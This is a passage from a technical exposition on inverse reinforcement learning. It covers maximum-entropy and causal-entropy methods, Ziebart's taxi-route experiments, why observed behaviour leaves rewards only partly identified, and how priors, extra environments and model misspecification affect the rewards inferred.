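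### Predicting taxi routes

The 2008 study tested the model on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the models to a fifth of the remaining trips and kept 7,403 for testing. The features were road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Each model predicted the route of a trip from its start and end.

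| Model | Route distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of distance | Average log probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin model looks for weights under which the observed routes score much higher than all others. Maximum entropy did best on every measure, but its lead over the action-based model in matched distance was only about 1.5 percentage points. Its lead of 1.06 in log probability is more impressive, since it means that the maximum-entropy model typically gave the driver's actual route about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-based model did.

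All three measures concern routes, so two models with quite different weights could have had the same scores. The study also produced time penalties for turns and road types, including a fixed 1.4 seconds for each road segment, but nobody had an independent record of what the drivers valued to compare them with.

### When the outcome depends on chance

When actions have uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(θ·f_ζ) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. They presented this as an approximation that works when chance has a limited effect on behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) still gives this formula for random environments.

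Gleave and Toyer use an example to explain what goes wrong. An agent can take a long path that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. Ignoring discounting, the formula gives the long path a weight of e¹ = 2.72, the successful shortcut 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, and the failed shortcut practically nothing. Under the formula, the agent would take the shortcut a third of the time and almost never fail, which is impossible because half of all attempts at the shortcut fail.

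Discounting makes the problem worse. If the discount factor is 0.2 and the long path arrives one step later, the long path is worth 0.2 and has a weight of 1.22. The formula then gives the shortcut a probability of 53 per cent, although the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. It treats the agent as if it could avoid the bad outcome by accepting a fixed penalty of log 2. Someone who fitted this formula to an agent that refuses the shortcut therefore couldn't attribute the refusal to the risk.

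*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later derived the formula rigorously, without the earlier approximation, as the distribution over paths that departs least from the transition probabilities while matching the feature counts. The paper's exact algorithm recovered rewards better than the earlier approximate ones. However, the minimisation still allows distributions that no policy could produce, because they can make lucky transitions more likely than they really are.

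Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed the quantity being maximised. The entropy of a whole path has two parts. One comes from the agent's choices and the other from the environment's randomness. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results, as if drivers enjoyed roads with random delays. Causal entropy keeps only the agent's part,

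Σₜ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where the probability of each action depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Maximising this while matching the average feature counts gives the policy

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

with

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

Here γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The calculation now averages over possible next states before taking the exponential. The shortcut has a Q of −49.5, and the agent takes it with probability about 3 × 10⁻²². The gradient used to find θ is still the observed feature counts minus the predicted ones.

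Replacing the log-sum in V with a maximum would give the standard equations for the best policy. The log-sum adds a bonus for having options. For example, a junction with two continuations, each worth v, has a value of v + log 2, or about v + 0.69. The agent is therefore soft-optimal: it maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its own actions. When each action has only one possible result, the environment contributes no entropy, so the 2008 and 2010 methods agree.

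### What the method guarantees

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives the main argument for using maximum entropy to predict behaviour. Suppose a forecaster knows only a driver's average feature counts, assigns probability p to the route the driver then takes, and incurs a loss of −log p. Of all forecasts, the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest expected loss in the worst case.

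The log of a maximum-entropy probability is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, so its average depends only on the average features, which are the same for every driver who meets the constraints. For the three-route commuter, the losses on the routes are 0.484, 1.318 and 2.152. The average loss is 0.901 whether the commuter splits the mornings evenly between the first two routes or takes the shortest route three-quarters of the time and the longest otherwise. This number is also the entropy of the maximum-entropy distribution. No other forecast has a better worst case, because the commuter might be following that distribution, and every other forecast would then have an average loss above 0.901. A forecaster who put all the probability on the first two routes would do better if the commuter used only those, but would suffer an infinite loss the first time the commuter took the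 third.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that causal entropy has the same property when the environment reveals its states one at a time. This is a reason to use these methods for prediction if you care about the worst case and score forecasts by log probability. Grünwald and Dawid show that other scores lead to other entropies. They take no position on whether anyone should adopt the maximum-entropy principle, and warn that minimax reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

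The guarantee also applies only while the average feature counts stay the same. When the government abolishes the toll, drivers change their routes and these averages change, so the old constraints no longer describe their behaviour. Predicting behaviour after such a change was the main reason to infer rewards instead of copying behaviour. That requires the right weights, but the toll-hater's weights and the river-lover's can both give a small log loss on the old roads.

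Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's experiment with a simulated helicopter has the same limitation. They generated five imperfect demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to a good controller. Maximum-margin planning learned a poor controller from them, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller built from the causal method's cost function flew at least as well as the demonstrations, judged by the true cost. The researchers had written the true cost themselves, but they used it only to score the flights and didn't check whether the learned cost function was correct.

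In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) studied the soft-optimal version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with rewards that are linear in known features. They proved that the method's error in predicting trajectories, beyond that of the best available weights, shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of demonstrations n grows. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate. Both results hold even if no weights describe the expert exactly.

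The result about weights uses an error measure that scales each direction of error by the curvature of the fitting problem. A direction that makes no difference to behaviour has no curvature, so mistaking someone who hates tolls for someone who loves the river would count as zero error. The result therefore doesn't guarantee finding the true reward.

Many later systems also replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer point out that the original justification relied on matching feature counts, so it doesn't apply to these systems, although they seem to work well in practice.

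### Routes mistaken for rewards

The method maximises the entropy of a distribution over trajectories, but several standard references describe it as if the entropy concerned rewards. Gammelli and colleagues write that it "aims to find a distribution over reward functions", although the formula that follows is an integral over trajectories and the method produces a single vector of weights. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the whole family of methods as obtaining "a distribution over potential reward functions", then a paragraph later correctly describe Ziebart's method as recovering a distribution over trajectories. They also describe a variant that uses a distribution over deterministic policies, which is still a distribution over behaviour.

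Other descriptions are merely imprecise. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) presents the principle as a way to obtain "the unique reward function", while treating the distribution as one over behaviours. Gleave and Toyer write that the principle can break ties between reward functions that lead to the same feature counts. Strictly, it breaks ties between policies, and any reward functions that produce the chosen policy remain tied. Their introduction is clearer, and contrasts the method's single estimate with Bayesian IRL, which infers a distribution over rewards. Two 2026 papers, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe the distribution correctly, so the mistake is common but not universal.

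Suppose the three-route commuter's trips average 25 minutes. After we observe 100 mornings, the standard error of the estimated weight on a minute of driving is about 0.014. After 10,000 mornings with the same average, it is about 0.0014. The entropy of the route distribution is 0.90 in both cases, because the commuter still varies the route. If we treated this entropy as our uncertainty about the commuter's values, we would wrongly conclude that we had learned nothing from the extra mornings.

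The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a driver always takes the same road, the entropy over routes is almost zero, and someone could misread that as near-certainty about what the driver wants.

### Where a prior over the weights comes in

The basic method has no prior over θ, but practical versions usually add one, often under the name of regularisation. Feature averages from a small sample are unreliable, so it makes sense not to match them exactly. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire for this case. If we allow the predicted average of feature k to differ from the observed one by up to βₖ, the maximum-entropy problem becomes that of maximising

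L(θ) − Σ βₖ|θₖ|.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each weight. For the three-route commuter, a tolerance of one minute lets the predicted average rise to 26 minutes, and the estimated weight moves from −0.083 to −0.064. With a tolerance of five minutes or more, the weight is zero.

Multiplying the penalty by the number of demonstrations n and taking the exponential of the negative gives a prior on the weights, proportional to exp(−nΣ βₖ|θₖ|). The estimate is then the most probable list of weights under Bayes' rule. An L2 penalty, which penalises the square of each weight, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, by Dudík and Schapire, covers both kinds of penalty and mixtures of them. Even the taxi study had something like a prior, because its fitting algorithm had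 an effect similar to an L1 penalty.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes maximum-entropy IRL with a general penalty on the reward function. If the penalty measures how far a distribution over rewards departs from a chosen prior, the method resembles Bayesian IRL. The analyst has to add that distribution, and the entropy of behaviour is a separate term.

When different sets of weights fit the data equally well, the penalty determines which set is chosen. Suppose we record minutes, pounds of toll and miles of river for the two-road commuter, who takes the back road on 88 per cent of mornings. The back road has 10 more minutes, 3 fewer pounds and 3 more miles of river, and its total reward must be higher by 2 to match that percentage. With a very light L2 penalty, the estimated weights are about +0.17 for a minute, −0.05 for a pound and +0.05 for a mile of river, which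 imply that the commuter mainly enjoys long drives. An L1 penalty attributes the preference entirely to driving time, with a weight of +0.2 for a minute and zero for tolls and river.

If we record time in hours instead, the toll and the river account for almost all of the preference under the L2 penalty, with weights of −0.33 and +0.33. Both sets of weights fit the observed mornings equally well and produce the same entropy over roads. But if the toll is abolished, the earlier weights predict that the commuter will take the back road on 86 per cent of mornings, while the new ones predict 73 per cent.

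## What can behaviour never settle about values?

Each possible sequence of the two-road commuter's mornings has the same probability under both sets of weights, so watching more mornings will never show which set is right. We call such reward functions tied. Some ties make no practical difference, but other tied reward functions lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

### The tie formula

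Recall that a soft-optimal agent's policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Suppose we know the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor exactly. The only unknown on the right is V, the long-run value of each state, and we can replace it with any function of state, ν:

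r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)].

To check this, suppose an agent has this reward, and try Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s). Then V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) = ν(s) + log Σₐ π(a | s) = ν(s), because the probabilities add up to one. Putting V = ν into r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] gives log π(a | s) + ν(s), which is the Q we tried. These equations have only one solution, so this Q is correct. The agent's policy is exp(Q − V), which is π. So every choice of ν gives a reward that produces the observed policy, and every reward that produces it has this form.

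In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) traces the result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of repeated choice, and to Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch, who gave the version for soft-optimal agents in 2021.

For example, suppose a retiree has a house in the country and a flat in town. Each morning he either stays or travels to the other place. He stays with probability 0.8 in the country and 0.5 in town. His discount factor is 0.9. The table gives three rewards that produce exactly this behaviour.

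| | ν = 0 in both places | ν = 10 in town, 0 in the country | ν = 10 in the country, 0 in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the country | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Travel to town | −1.61 | −10.61 | 8.39 |
| Stay in town | −0.69 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| Travel to the country | −0.69 | 9.31 | −9.69 |

If ν is 10 in town, he hates the journey to town and loves the journey back. If ν is 10 in the country, it is the other way round. In this second case, travelling to town brings 8.39 at once and leaves him in a place worth 0, while staying in the country brings 0.78 and leaves him in a place worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The totals, 8.39 and 9.78, differ by 1.39, or log 4, so he stays four times as often as he travels, as observed.

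With ν = 0, the reward is the log of the policy. Anyone who knows how often an agent takes each action can therefore write down a reward that explains its behaviour perfectly without learning anything about its motives.

### Why some ties are harmless

Adding ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)] to a reward is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are best. Along any path, the added terms are

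ν(s₀) − γν(s₁) + γν(s₁) − γ²ν(s₂) + γ²ν(s₂) − …

and everything after ν(s₀) cancels. The total changes by the value of ν at the starting state, whatever the agent does next. Shaping moves reward from one time to another without changing how any two policies compare.

The retiree's three rewards therefore agree about much more than his current habits. Under all three, if he starts in the country, staying there for ever is worth 9.5 units more than travelling every day. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this fact to compare policies by substituting the log of the observed policy for the unknown reward. Its method can also predict how a soft-optimal agent would behave if someone removed one of its options, such as a treatment from a doctor's menu. The tied rewards all give the same prediction,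 as long as the consequences of the remaining options and the discount factor don't change.

### Ties for other kinds of agent

The reward may also depend on the state an action leads to. A driver might value finding a parking space as well as choosing a particular car park. Suppose a car park has a free space half the time. A reward of 4 for finding a space and 0 for not finding one averages 2, and so does the reverse. We can't tell these two rewards apart by watching how often drivers choose the car park. Researchers call a change from one to the other redistribution, since it moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

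*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions produce the same behaviour under each of three standard models of behaviour. It assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and that an optimal agent takes each of the equally best actions some of the time.

| Model of the agent | Changes that leave the policy the same | What tied rewards agree on in the same environment |
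|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Which policies are best |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Soft-optimal | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

Optimal agents reveal the least about their rewards because they never make mistakes. If an optimal commuter always takes the back road, the back road could be better than the motorway by 0.01 units or by 1,000. We also can't tell how the commuter would rank the motorway against a third road. If a commuter takes the motorway by mistake 12 per cent of the time, we can infer that the back road is better by 2 units, but only if we know how the chance of a mistake depends on reward.

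The Boltzmann-rational model has the same ties as the soft-optimal model, but starts from a different reward. With confidence α, its formula is

r(s, a) = (1/α) log(π(a | s) / π(a* | s)) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)],

where a* is the most probable action in state s. The first term is zero for the best action and negative for the others. An analyst therefore has to choose the right model as well as the right ν.

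In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculated how many independent directions the ties cover. With |S| states and |A| actions, shaping gives |S| directions and redistribution gives |S||A|(|S| − 1). For 10 states and 3 actions, a reward that depends on the next state has 300 entries and 280 tied directions. The remaining 20 equal the number of free entries in the policy. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute and only the 10 shaping directions are tied, which is why the policy was ten numbers short in the earlier count. A more detailed reward function adds unknowns, but behaviour provides no more information about them.

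These counts apply to an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state. An observer who only watches the agent never sees it choose in a state that no path leads to, so the reward there can be anything.

### When ties change behaviour

Suppose that whenever the retiree travels to town, a friend now drives him back to the country that evening. He will wake up in the country whatever he does, so his choice depends only on the immediate rewards. The three rewards, which previously produced identical behaviour, now produce different behaviour: with ν = 0, he goes to town on 20 per cent of days; with ν = 10 in town, on about 0.003 per cent; and with ν = 10 in the country, on 99.95 per cent.

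The car park is similar. Suppose the owners expand it so that a space is free 90 per cent of the time. The average reward for choosing it is now 3.6 for the driver who wants a space and 0.4 for the driver who prefers not to find one. Street parking has a reward of 2, so the first driver would choose the car park 83 per cent of the time and the second 17 per cent. We would dismiss the second driver as absurd, but only because of what we already know about drivers, since the earlier choices gave no evidence against that preference.

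Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities, one for the environment where we learn the reward and one for the environment where we use it. We can choose any average reward in the new environment for each state and action whose transitions differ, and some reward will have those averages and still be tied with the true reward in the old environment.

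The change in the environment can also be small. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that, however slightly the transitions change, some rewards that were tied before the change are at a distance of 1 after it.

They illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any rightward step, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any leftward step, while another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for trying to move right, −1 for trying to move left and 0 for trying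 to move up or down. If the grid dries out so that every move goes straight, an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

Discount factors cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or through B, and we add 900 to the reward for going from A to B and subtract 1,000 from the reward for going from B to C. At a discount factor of 0.9 these changes cancel, because the loss comes one step later and counts as 900. At 0.89 the loss counts as 890, so the route through B gains 10 units, which may be enough to reverse the agent's choice.

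These theorems cover all possible rewards, however strange or large. A real driver probably doesn't want to fail to find a parking space. If we limit the changes on the route through B to a hundredth of their size, the same shift in discount factor makes a difference of only 0.1. So tied rewards may give similar predictions after a small change, but only if we have grounds for excluding the extreme ones, and we cannot get those grounds from the observed behaviour.

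Abolishing the toll creates an even larger gap, because the commuter has never been offered a fast trip at no charge. Skalse and colleagues note that when the old and new environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases, which in Bayesian terms are its prior. By contrast, if the council closed one of several roads and left the others unchanged, all the tied rewards would give the same prediction.

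### Why the prior odds never change

Let R₁ and R₂ be tied, and let O be any record of states and actions. Its probability under a reward R is

P(O | R) = P(s₀) × π_R(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) × …

The starting state and the transitions do not depend on R, which enters only through the policy π_R. Since R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy, P(O | R₁) = P(O | R₂). Bayes' rule then gives

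P(R₁ | O) / P(R₂ | O) = [P(O | R₁) P(R₁)] / [P(O | R₂) P(R₂)] = P(R₁) / P(R₂).

This holds for every record of any length, which is why the odds between the toll-hater and the river-lover never moved.

We can say more by using the tie formula to describe each reward as a pair, the policy π it produces and a function ν. The likelihood depends only on π, and therefore

P(π, ν | O) = P(π | O) P(ν | π).

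With enough data, P(π | O) concentrates on the true policy. The remaining uncertainty about ν is given by P(ν | π), the prior's distribution over ν for an agent with that policy.

However, our beliefs about a tied direction can change as data arrive, which may look like learning. Suppose we have watched the two-road commuter for so long that we know the back road is better by exactly 2. If our prior for each road's reward was an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, our estimates are 1 for the back road and −1 for the motorway, each with a standard deviation of 0.71. If our prior variance for the back road was 4 instead, the estimates are 1.6 and −0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.89. In both cases the estimates moved away from zero, but the data gave us only the difference of 2. The prior determined how to split it, and more data would not reduce the standard deviations.

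The proof doesn't depend on where the prior came from, so it also applies to a maximum-entropy prior. Such a prior may spread probability more evenly over the tied rewards than other priors do, but the conclusion along a tied direction is still whatever the prior implied. The same is true of methods that prefer rewards with many zeros, or that report the reward centroid, which is the average of the tied rewards within some bounds.

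### Breaking ties with new environments

If some ties show up only when circumstances change, we can try to watch the agent in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the agent has the same reward in two environments, the tie formula must hold in both:

log π₁(a | s) + ν₁(s) − γE₁[ν₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + ν₂(s) − γE₂[ν₂(s′)].

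With 10 states and 3 actions, this gives 30 equations for the 20 unknown values of ν₁ and ν₂. The equations can never determine whether a constant has been added to every reward, because that doesn't change behaviour in either environment. If the environments differ in enough ways, this constant is the only thing left undetermined.

The retiree's new lift home is a second environment of this kind. The log odds that he travels to town on a given day now equal the reward for travelling minus the reward for staying, which the tie formula gives as −1.39 + 0.9 × (ν(country) − ν(town)). If we see him travel on half of the days, the log odds are zero, so ν(country) exceeds ν(town) by 1.54. If we set ν(town) to zero, the four rewards in the order of the earlier table are −0.07, −0.07, −0.69 and −2.08. We now know that he doesn't mind the journey to town but dislikes making his own way back, and only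 the constant is still unknown.

This depends on the reward staying the same. If he dislikes owing his friend a favour, his choices after the lifts begin will also reflect that dislike, and we would wrongly attribute its effect to the journey. We also need an environment that differs in the right way. Watching him at another house and flat with the same journeys would teach us nothing. A change of discount factor could also break ties, but we would need to know both factors, and van der Laan and colleagues note that identifying even one from observed choices takes extra assumptions or other information.

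Asking people to compare short pieces of behaviour can be more informative than watching them. Skalse and colleagues considered a person who compares every possible pair of sequences, including single steps, and chooses each sequence with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Unlimited data from such comparisons determine the reward completely, except for transitions that can never happen. If the person compares only full sequences from the usual starting points, some rewards that differ only by shaping remain indistinguishable. The result also depends heavily on the exact form of the person's errors, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how much better one sequence is than another, and someone who never made mistakes would reveal less.

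### Fixing the reward by convention

Economists who study repeated choices often single out one reward function by fixing part of it in advance. For example, they may assume that one action in each state, called the anchor action, has a reward of zero. In Kang's description of John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and its payoff is set in the model rather than estimated.

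If the anchor action has zero reward, the tie formula becomes

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s),

where the average is over the states that the anchor action may lead to. This has a single solution for V, and putting V back into the tie formula gives every other reward.

For the retiree, we could give staying put a reward of zero in both places. V is then 0.223/0.1 = 2.23 in the country and 0.693/0.1 = 6.93 in town, so travelling to town has a reward of −5.62 and travelling back has a reward of 4.23. If we give travelling a reward of zero instead, staying has a reward of 0.95 in the country and 0.43 in town. Both conventions fit his behaviour perfectly, but when his friend offers the lift, the first predicts that he will go to town on 0.4 per cent of days and the second predicts 28 per cent.

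Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which behaviour the model can explain. That is a good reason to consider it harmless in the original environment. In a new environment, the model's predictions are right only if the anchor has the assumed reward or if the error in that reward does not affect them. Sometimes there is a good case for the assumption. van der Laan and colleagues suggest assigning zero reward to an outside option when that is reasonable, or using separate data that records actual rewards.

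We could also assume that the reward depends only on where the agent is, not on what it does. Behaviour can contradict this assumption. When the retiree is in town, he stays half the time, so under this assumption the town and the country must have equal long-run value. But when he is in the country, he stays 80 per cent of the time, so the country must be worth more. No reward of this kind fits him. Kang explains that when such a reward does fit, whether it is unique up to a constant depends on how actions move the agent between states.

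### Values or rationality?

So far we have assumed that we know how the agent turns rewards into choices. If we don't, there are many more ties. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes an agent as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, which is the rule that turns rewards into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

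For any reward whatsoever, some planner makes it compatible, namely the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. The commuter who takes the back road might therefore have any of these descriptions:

- The commuter dislikes tolls and chooses the better road.
- The commuter values nothing, and takes the back road out of a fixed habit.
- The commuter values doing exactly what they do, and looks no further ahead than the next action.
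- The commuter loves tolls and always chooses the worse road.

Once we allow for habit, the zero reward becomes plausible again, though Bayes' rule had almost ruled it out when we knew that the commuter was trying to choose well.

The toll-lover is an example of a general construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward whatever p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. This holds in every environment, so unlike the retiree's ties, the ambiguity remains when we watch the agent in new circumstances.

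Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward would probably not give a realistic account of a person. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The fixed habit and the reward for doing whatever one does are almost that simple, since we can build each from the policy with a few extra lines of code. A realistic account has to include much more, such as the strength of each of the person's biases. For example, people offer different prices for goods after seeing irrelevant digits from their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

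Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex, and support this with qualitative arguments. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the right answer is very short. Their case against using simplicity to separate (p, R) from (−p, −R) is stronger, because in any ordinary language the two programs differ by little more than a pair of minus signs.

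Now suppose that an observer gives equal weight to a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R. Both predict the same behaviour, so the weights stay equal, and the average reward is

½R + ½(−R) = 0.

More generally, if a prior gives every pair (p, R) the same probability as (−p, −R), the average reward is zero after any observations. A prior designed to be neutral about both values and rationality could easily have this symmetry. In the commuter's case, the observer is sure that the choice of road matters by 2 units but does not know in which direction, so the average of zero does not mean that the observer thinks the commuter is indifferent.

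If the weight on the maximiser is w, the average is (2w − 1)R, which is 0.8R at w = 0.9 and 0.02R at w = 0.51. Any weight above one half ranks policies correctly, so a small assumption about rationality is enough to get the ranking. The size of the average still depends on w. At w = 0.51, a helper would count the commuter's 2-unit preference as only 0.04 and ignore it if satisfying it meant a loss of 0.1 to someone else.

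### Assuming or learning rationality

Mindermann and Armstrong don't dispute that people are not minimisers and that w should therefore be close to one, but they argue that such an assumption has to come from outside the observed behaviour. They call it a normative assumption. They also point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. They hope a few of these would be enough for an algorithm to infer the rest from data.

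One attempt to infer the reward function of a systematically irrational agent starts with a planner close to Boltzmann-rational and adjusts it to fit the agent's behaviour. This starting point works like a prior that favours near-rational planners. It excludes a planner that minimises reward, but it may not distinguish an unusual preference from an unusual bias when both are plausible.

A second reply is to learn someone's biases from tasks where we already know the goal. If we ask a volunteer to find the cheapest route in a driving game, we know the reward and can see the policy, so we can infer the planner and then use it to work out the volunteer's values in ordinary life. This requires the biases to be the same in both settings, and people may plan differently in a game than on the way to work. We also have to assume that the volunteer wants the cheapest route and is trying to find it,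 because a minimiser who wanted the most expensive route would behave in the same way. That assumption is usually safe, and the practical difficulties may be greater. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues met significant challenges when they tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

In an essay on these problems, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit whichever day she does it, and the benefit of finishing falls slightly with each day of delay, so a rational agent would start on the first day or not at all. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer that assumed Alice was optimal apart from random slips. After six days of delay, this observer was very confident that she did not care about the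 task. When she finished it on the ninth day, the observer attributed the whole sequence to random slips, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to about its starting value. A second observer, which allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, never became confident that she didn't care.

Wrong beliefs about what an agent knows can be just as misleading. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. An observer can also predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about values. If a person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on day 100, an observer who thinks they enjoy boring work will predict their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time.

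*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines when an analyst can tolerate using the wrong model of how an agent's reward determines its behaviour. The agent has reward R*, and the analyst infers a reward that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed model. That model is robust to the error if every reward inferred this way has the same best policies as R*. A stricter standard requires every inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as R*.

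Skalse and Abate (2024) found that an analyst who assumes the agent is optimal has no room for error in that assumption, whether the aim is to find the best policies or to rank all policies. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the right best policies as long as the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often. The analyst will get the whole ranking right only if the agent really is Boltzmann-rational, but can be wrong about the value of α. Similarly, an analyst who assumes soft optimality will get the ranking right only if the agent is soft-optimal, but can be wrong about how much the agent values randomness.

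The retiree example shows how a small mistake about the model can matter. Suppose he is really Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, and his reward is zero for everything except travelling to town, which has a reward of −1.39. This produces the behaviour we observed, and in town he is indifferent between staying and going back. An analyst who assumes he is soft-optimal will conclude that going back is better by 0.42. The soft-optimal model includes a bonus for random choices, and his choices are most random in town. Since he does not stay there more often to collect the bonus, the analyst infers that he finds town less pleasant.

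None of the three models is robust to using the wrong transition probabilities or, except in trivial environments, the wrong discount factor. Some pairs of rewards produce the same behaviour in the real agent but are nearly opposite in the analyst's version of the environment. The analyst therefore gives the same answer for both and must be badly wrong about at least one. As with the route through B, an error of only 0.01 in the analyst's discount factor can cause this, but the rewards involved may have to be very large.

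Small errors in measuring the policy can also reverse which option we infer is better. The commuter takes the back road 50.025 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.001, and 49.975 per cent if it is worse by 0.001. Skalse and Abate proved that every continuous model of behaviour has this weakness, but their proof relies on rewards very close to zero. They consider such rewards unlikely and suggest excluding them by setting a minimum size, which is another assumption the analyst has to make before seeing any behaviour.

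## What changes when the map from values to choices is not linear?

Behaviour reveals some facts about values, such as how much the commuter prefers the back road to the motorway. Even for these, the sensor method doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on the reading being proportional to the current, and doubling a preference does not double the probability of acting on it.

A single repeated choice is enough to show the difference. Suppose a person chooses between options A and B, and A's reward is higher by Δ. The person picks A with probability

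p = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)).

Raising Δ from 0 to 2 raises p from 0.5 to 0.88. Raising it from 8 to 10 raises p from 0.9997 to 0.99995, a change too small to detect by watching behaviour.

### A flat prior on rewards is a confident prior on choices

If an observer knows only that Δ lies between −10 and 10, the maximum-entropy distribution is uniform over that range. The person picks A more than 95 per cent of the time if Δ is above ln 19 (about 2.94), and picks B that often if Δ is below −2.94. Together these regions cover (20 − 5.89)/20, or 71 per cent, of the range. So an observer who meant to assume as little as possible about the person's values starts out fairly sure that the person's choices are very predictable.

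If a detector's reading is three times the current, a uniform prior on currents from −10 to 10 gives a uniform prior on readings from −30 to 30. The curve σ instead maps most of the range of Δ to values of p near 0 or 1. A small step dp covers a stretch of Δ of length dp/(p(1 − p)), so a uniform prior on Δ from −10 to 10 gives p a density of 1/(20p(1 − p)), which is about 25 times as high at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5.

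An observer could instead start with a uniform prior on p, which also has maximum entropy, but on the scale of p. A third option is Harold Jeffreys's prior, which gives the same beliefs whichever scale we use to calculate it. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much information one observation provides about the unknown quantity. The Fisher information for Δ is p(1 − p), so the Jeffreys prior has density 1/(π√(p(1 − p))) on the scale of p.

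We can compare the three priors by how likely they make it that the person repeats a choice. Seeing the person choose A once multiplies the weight on each p by p, so the probability of a second A is the prior average of p² divided by the prior average of p. All three priors treat A and B alike, so the average of p is one half and the probability of a second A is twice the average of p².

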